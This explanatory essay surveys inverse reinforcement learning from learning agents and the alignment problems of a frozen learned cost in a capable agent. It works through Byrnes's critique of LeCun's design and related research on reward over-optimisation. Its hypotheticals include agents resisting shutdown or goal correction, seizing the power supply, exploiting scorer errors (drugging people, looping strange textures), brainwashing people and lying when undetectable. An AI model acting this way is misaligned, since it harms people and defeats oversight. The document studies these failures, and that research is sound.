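Most IRL algorithms assume that the person already knows what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. Suppose the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well as the learner by assuming that the learner's latest choice is the best one. The paper proves that no algorithm is guaranteed to learn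 more than this. For example, someone who always picks thrillers may love them and hate comedies, or may like both equally.

The observer can learn more if the learner is noisily rational and their reward estimates approach the truth. The observer can then count the choices and convert the frequencies into rewards, as with fruit and cake. Early mistakes distort the counts, but if the learner improves quickly enough, the average error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T over T choices. When choices have later consequences, the method recovers each action's total future reward, not its immediate reward. It also ignores the order of the choices, so it averages away the effects of learning instead of using them as evidence.

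Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, do use the changes as evidence. They assume that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that increases its expected reward fastest:

θ_new = θ_old + α∇J

The parameters θ determine the policy, J is the expected total reward and α is the learning rate. Suppose a child chooses between a sweet drink and a bitter one, and takes the sweet one with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). The gradient of J with respect to θ is then p(1 − p) times the reward gap between the drinks. If one update with α = 0.4 raises θ from 0 to 0.2, p rises from 50% to 55% and the reward gap is 0.2/(0.4 × 0.25) = 2. The child's preference is therefore measurable while the child still takes the bitter drink almost half the time.

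With a learning rate of 0.8, the same change would imply a gap of only 1. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) deals with this by assuming that the observer knows the learning rate and every state and action, which is reasonable when the learner is a program. Ramponi and colleagues tested their method on grid worlds and simulated robots.

Whether watching someone learn can also distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it depends on how they learn. Shaping adds the same amount to the total reward of every policy, so it doesn't change the gradient. A learner that followed the gradient exactly would therefore learn in the same way under either reward function. A TD learner that starts with all values at zero would learn differently. On the first evening, reaching the table gives a TD error of 0 under the original reward for dinner and 0.8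 under the shaped one. If a dog then eats the meal, only the second learner has learned anything that favours going to the table the next day.

Human infants are the obvious subjects, and some large collections of video already exist. SAYCam has about 500 hours from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months. BabyView has 863 hours from 31 children in the version that *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) uses. Researchers have used these recordings to study how a machine, or a child, could learn to see and to understand words. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020) trains vision models on SAYCam, and *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) simulates word learning for each of its three children. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) examines how well what children see matches what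 they hear.

None of these studies tries to infer what the children found rewarding, and nobody seems to have applied a method designed for agents that are still learning to infant video. The soundtracks presumably include crying and laughter, which are more direct signs of good and bad moments than anything in a log of adult choices. But the cameras are mounted on the children's heads, so they don't film the children's faces. The recordings also begin at about six months, when a baby has already learned a good deal about who feeds it.

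The gaps between recordings are a bigger problem. The SAYCam children wore the camera for one or two hours a week. If a girl pats a dog one Saturday and screams at it the next, the recordings may well not show what happened in between.

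## What would happen if a learned cost were built into a capable agent?

Suppose an engineer trains a cost function that agrees with people's judgements on every recording available for testing. LeCun's design requires the intrinsic cost to stay fixed, so the engineer freezes the function and installs it in an agent. The agent's behaviour will then depend largely on the cost the function assigns to situations that appear in no recording, some of which the agent will create itself.

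### A frozen score for joy, praise, company and pain

Byrnes worked through such a case in his 2023 post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, starting from his scheme of a frozen network that predicts people's ratings of a robot's video. The robot flails at random while its camera records, and raters answer five questions about each frame on a scale from 1 to 10: is the robot interacting with people, are people nearby feeling joy, does the robot have human company, is someone praising it, and is someone in pain? The first four count in favour of the situation and the last counts against it. The engineer adds the network's score to the terms for the robot's own pain, hunger and curiosity.

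Suppose the robot straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin, until they are so delirious that they keep thanking it for the drugs. They would be close by, joyful, grateful and free of pain, so the scene could get the best possible answer to all five questions. With equal weights, its average would be (10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 1)/5 = 7.8. A pleasant family dinner with ratings of 8, 7, 10, 2 and 1 would average only 5.2.

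The network may not have made an error here, because honest raters might well have given the same answers. The problem is that none of the five questions is about whether the people agreed to this. The engineer could add a sixth about consent, but would also have to think of everything else the questions leave out.

Byrnes guesses that some failure of this general kind is likely, and sees no strong reason to expect otherwise. He doesn't claim that the robot would certainly do this, and points out that he isn't trying to get heroin himself, however good it might feel.

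### Two generalisation problems

Even with better questions, the robot would rely on two learned functions that may fail on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike their training data. The frozen scorer has to rate situations the raters never saw, and the trainable critic has to estimate the future cost of plans nobody has carried out.

To illustrate the scorer's problem, Byrnes imagines that the robot enjoys films of happy people because the scorer scores them as if the people were really there. The robot starts making its own films and finds that changing the picture's texture in certain ways produces an extraordinarily good score. It ends up watching strange textures on a loop. The robot then has a reason to stop anyone who wants to switch the film off, though its behaviour seems harmless otherwise.

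The critic's problem appears when a robot can invent new technology and so consider plans that would change the world. The critic was not trained on anything similar, so some of its cost estimates for these plans will be far too low. The planner searches for the plan with the lowest expected cost, so it will tend to pick a plan whose cost has been underestimated.

Byrnes calls both problems adversarial because this agent searches for strange inputs, whereas most software encounters them by accident. Suppose the true quality of plans and the critic's errors both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated of ten plans scores about 2.2 points above average, and about 1.1 of those points are error. With 1,000 plans, those figures rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. The longer search still helps in this example because the true quality of the chosen plan rises too. If huge errors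 are more common than huge improvements, a longer search mostly finds errors.

The agent may be able to find them without acting. *Reward model hacking as a challenge for reward learning* considers agents that can work out a high-scoring sequence of actions without trying it. The engineer may therefore see no warning during training. LeCun's agent could search for such sequences especially efficiently because its cost is differentiable, which allows the same kind of calculation that researchers use to make images that fool classifiers.

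An engineer could add a penalty for unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the obvious versions to stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

### Reading the agent's own model of the world

One commenter objected that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's design receives the latent variables of the perception module and world model, not raw video. These variables are the internal numbers that represent what the agent perceives or predicts. Textures might not mislead a scorer that read them if the world model had correctly represented the scene as a film.

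Byrnes replied that this might reduce the scorer's problem but wouldn't remove it, and would leave the critic's problem unchanged. It would also make labelling harder. Someone may feel physically good but be in mental distress, and the latent variables may represent either, depending on what the agent is thinking about. The right label would then depend on those thoughts, which raters can't read. Asking a video model for the labels, as McCluskey suggested, wouldn't solve this.

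The latent variables also change as the world model learns. If one represents smiling when the engineer freezes the scorer, and later comes to represent bared teeth in general, the scorer will start to reward snarls even though its weights have not changed. Freezing the world model as well would prevent this, but the agent would stop learning about the world.

Byrnes had come to lean towards a related approach by July 2026, when he published *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. The AI would watch a lot of video of people and form its own concepts of their emotions, and programmers would then find those concepts inside the model and label them. He has not resolved the dilemma of how to update the labels as the model changes.

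Some evidence from language models suggests that internal variables help. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model's internal activity looked clearly different when it was exploiting such flaws. The paper proposes giving the reward model this activity as input and letting it adapt as the activity changes. An intrinsic cost that LeCun would accept could not adapt in this way.

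### Leventov's modified design

Roman Leventov's reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes additions to LeCun's architecture. One is an "Altruism Controller", which records how much the cost's social and self-interested terms usually contribute to plans in each context. For example, saving power might normally dominate when a robot plans an arm movement, while people's happiness should dominate when it plans its day. If the self-interested terms contribute more than usual to a plan for the day, or if the context is completely new, the controller makes the robot reconsider at a higher level or adjusts the module that proposes actions.

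This could catch a robot that neglects people to save its battery. It would be less useful against the drug scene, because that plan scores well on the social terms. The controller would first have to notice that the situation was new, and even then the robot would reconsider the plan using the same scorer.

Leventov also suggests adding components to the critic that check whether a plan shows a sound grasp of ethics, psychology, physics and other disciplines. He admits that people disagree about these disciplines, that he isn't sure a network could learn them by imitation, and that the whole project might need an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Byrnes replies that he would have no idea what code to write even if only one person's opinions mattered, so the disagreement isn't his main difficulty.

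A commenter on Byrnes's post also proposed treating immutability as a matter of degree. Engineers would update the intrinsic cost slowly, between versions of the AI, and would slow the world model's learning too, so that the intrinsic cost and the people supervising it could keep up. The commenter thought the high-level parts of the world model might have to stay nearly the same for five years at a time.

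Slow updating would at least let engineers correct a mistake such as rewarding snarls. But they would have to notice the mistake first, and a company that held back its AI's learning for five years would fall far behind its competitors. The agent may also resist the correction. Byrnes argues that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent others from changing that goal, since the new version would no longer pursue it.

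### Measurements of over-optimisation

*Over-optimisation* means training an agent on an imperfect learned reward until it does worse by the true reward. Researchers usually can't measure this directly, because they don't have the true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton therefore used one reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against those. As optimisation continued, the scores given by the original reward model rose and then fell. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) gives an extreme example of over-optimisation. Asked to name a company that gives back to the community, a model rambled about how companies should "ensure transparency and ensure integrity", over and over. The response got a learned reward of 7.1 but a reference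 reward of −0.9.

An agent may exploit errors in a learned cost even if that cost scores well on test data. Skalse, Fluri and colleagues showed in 2025 that a learned reward can have a low error on its training data and still lead to high regret (cited in *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Suppose a scorer is exactly right except in one situation in 10,000, which it rates 40 points too high. Its average error is only 0.004 points, but an agent that can bring about that situation at will may spend all its time there.

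A learned reward can also fail on *relearning*, when a new agent is trained on it. McKinney, Duan and colleagues study these failures in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, and point out that most research instead tests a learned reward on the agent that trained alongside it. An engineer who installs a frozen cost in a new robot needs relearning to work.

Optimising a learned reward doesn't always make the true reward fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a learned reward equal to the true one plus a constant ranks everything correctly. The paper cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The result depends on whether the learned reward's errors favour the behaviour that optimisation finds.

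Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. They model the true rewards of possible answers as a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons people have made between answers, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. K measures how far optimisation has moved the policy from the original, as a KL divergence. If p is 1 and K is unlimited, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ and a million allow at most 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true reward grew with the square root of ln M, in line with the theory's prediction, though the experiments again used a 70-billion-parameter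 model in place of people.

Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow only as fast as ln(pM), because faster growth risks over-optimisation. LeCun's planner has no such limit, since it keeps revising its actions until the predicted cost is low.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Skalse and colleagues, 2023) gives another rule for when to stop optimising a learned reward. It treats reward functions as directions and measures the angle between the learned reward and the true one. An engineer who knows that this angle is at most θ can stop as soon as further optimisation might lower the true reward. This can mean stopping too early and missing some true reward, because most of the rewards within that angle would still have been rising. The rule also requires knowing θ, and nobody knows the angle between a learned cost and the innate reward of a human brain.

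### When success and failure rise together

Luo and colleagues found a failure that standard tests miss. They trained simulated robots to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from existing reward models that judge robot videos. At first, the robots opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows how these figures changed with training, in percentage points.

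| Source of reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened only the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own record of success | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer could hardly tell the right drawer from the wrong one. It gave successful attempts an average score of 0.64 and attempts with the wrong drawer 0.61, while the average for all attempts was 0.32. The success rate looked good despite this. So did Robometer's overall accuracy, because most failed attempts achieved very little and it correctly gave them low scores.

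The effect follows from a standard formula for training that penalises large departures from the original policy:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β)

A smaller β means stronger optimisation. If every attempt of a given kind had the average score for that kind, a β of 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. Both would replace attempts that achieved little. On this task, then, a type of failure becomes more common if it scores above the average attempt, even when success scores higher. Similarly, a real robot arm opened only the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training and in 24.2% with policies trained on Robometer.

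Robometer's mistake is easy to fix in a simulator. Before computing the score, Luo and colleagues put the objects that the instruction didn't mention back in their original places and rendered the images again, which removed the credit for opening the wrong drawer. They can also predict the problem by scoring the untrained robot's attempts, and their predictions were correct in all nine of their studies.

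Neither remedy would obviously work for the robot that drugs people. The check needs examples of the failure, and a robot acting at random will never produce one by setting up a heroin drip. The repair needs a list of what the task is supposed to change, which is simple to write when the task is moving a drawer but not when it is bringing people joy.

Training an agent on a learned reward sometimes fails completely. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model often labelled a nut-assembly task as finished when it wasn't. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task.

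### Why more capable agents might do worse

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies when an agent's failures go from minor, such as a robot opening the wrong drawer, to disastrous. It considers objectives that score only outcomes, whatever actions produced them. LeCun's intrinsic cost is close to this, because it scores the discomfort of states.

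Marklund and colleagues compare two robots. A humanoid robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that skilfully maximises a randomly chosen reward function would rearrange the world to suit that function, and the result would probably contain little that people value. Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two levels. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective of this type will perform catastrophically unless the designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

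The theorem assumes that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for its objective, which no real agent does exactly. The conclusion also depends on nearly all possible outcomes being close to worthless. That seems plausible for an agent that can rearrange the whole world, but less so for a robot that can only tidy a kitchen.

### Adult values or innate reward?

The engineer also has to decide what the cost should contain. If it contained the learned values of adults, the agent would keep those values as they were at the time of the recordings, including any mistakes. An agent trained on home films from the 1950s would probably learn that smacking children is normal, and because its cost is fixed, it could not revise that value later as the people in the films could.

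Installing the innate reward instead would let the agent develop its own values, which would depend on how it grew up. Byrnes points out in the 2023 post that making a nice person may require growing up in a human body and a human community, at human speed, and he thinks raising an AI this way is infeasible. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018) are more hopeful in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*. Parents instil values by choosing what their children are exposed to, and a better understanding of human drives might let engineers choose an AI's surroundings just as carefully.

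But the innate reward contains much that nobody would want in a powerful machine. Sarma and colleagues' list of drives, taken from research on mammals, includes rage, fear and lust as well as care and play. Even hunger is a problem, because a robot that dislikes a low battery and suspects that people might not recharge it has a reason to charm them or to gain control of the power supply. Byrnes argues that treating the robot well would not be enough, because people without a conscience also feel hunger and pain, and they don't repay kindness with kindness.

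Mineault and colleagues see an advantage in drives that weaken as the agent satisfies them. An agent with such drives would gain less and less from turning the world into paperclips, the standard example of a goal taken too far. This would limit how much the agent wants at any one time, but it might still want to secure a supply far into the future.

In *Mammalian Value Systems*, Sarma and Hay (2016) suggest building on the drives that humans share with other mammals. They divide human values into these drives, human cognition, and thousands of years of culture. An AI that started with the drives could learn the rest by watching people and studying their books and films, and would need fewer examples than one that started with nothing. It might also find options that satisfy people who seem to disagree. If one friend wants Indian food because it is spicy and another wants Italian because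 of the noodles, Thai food may suit both.

Sarma and Hay sometimes treat the drives as the machine's first guess about what people value and sometimes as the core of its own goals. Russell distinguishes these two roles in his example of the morning coffee.

### Can an engineer keep only the good drives?

Mineault and colleagues propose that researchers identify human reward functions, build the useful ones into AI and leave out those that lead to aggression, power-seeking or sycophancy. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes says he would keep two of his four social rewards, sympathy and approval, and drop the other two, pleasure in an enemy's suffering and the wish to pick fights. In his simplified formula for social reward, an engineer could do this by keeping the value for friendship at or above zero.

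Sympathy alone would not be safe. Byrnes expects it to produce an agent that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible, which again leads to heroin drips. He hopes the approval reward would counteract this, because in people it produces pride, respect for others' wishes and attachment to social norms. Sympathy would have to be strong enough to influence the agent without overriding everything else, and he doesn't know how strong that is.

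The approval reward has its own danger, because a superintelligent AI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it. And if people are honest mainly because they might get caught, an AI that was certain it could get away with lying would stop being honest. Byrnes answers that people also act well out of pride when nobody can catch them, and may even care what a cartoon character would think of them. He concludes that this kind of virtue can survive a great imbalance of power, but only in certain conditions.

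If his theory is right, the parts are harder to separate than Mineault and colleagues hope. He traces status-seeking and norm-following to the same approval reward, so an engineer can't simply delete one and keep the other. An AI that wants a particular person's approval may also learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because that person reacts to the impression it makes.

Byrnes therefore puts more hope in a less direct route. Someone who hates being confused and loves to understand things may come to admire people who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being clear and honest too. Curiosity, which looked selfish in his criticism of LeCun, would then help produce honesty. An engineer who removed curiosity to make the agent safer might lose the honesty as well. Byrnes admits the plan looks convoluted and that he is still unsure of the mechanism.

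People who lack sympathy but are otherwise capable show that some drives can be missing without disabling the rest. This is evidence that an agent can function without kindness, but not that kindness would survive if an engineer removed anger and the desire for status.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives don't have to resemble ours, as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs that the AI actually receives, meaning those that give it a chance to go rogue. This is easier than copying human drives faithfully, and an engineer could attempt it without knowing how the hypothalamus works. The essay acknowledges that it leaves some worries unanswered, including that an AI with long-term goals will find a harmful plan that none of its scruples forbids. A capable agent also has some control over which inputs it receives, as the robot with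 the film of strange textures does.
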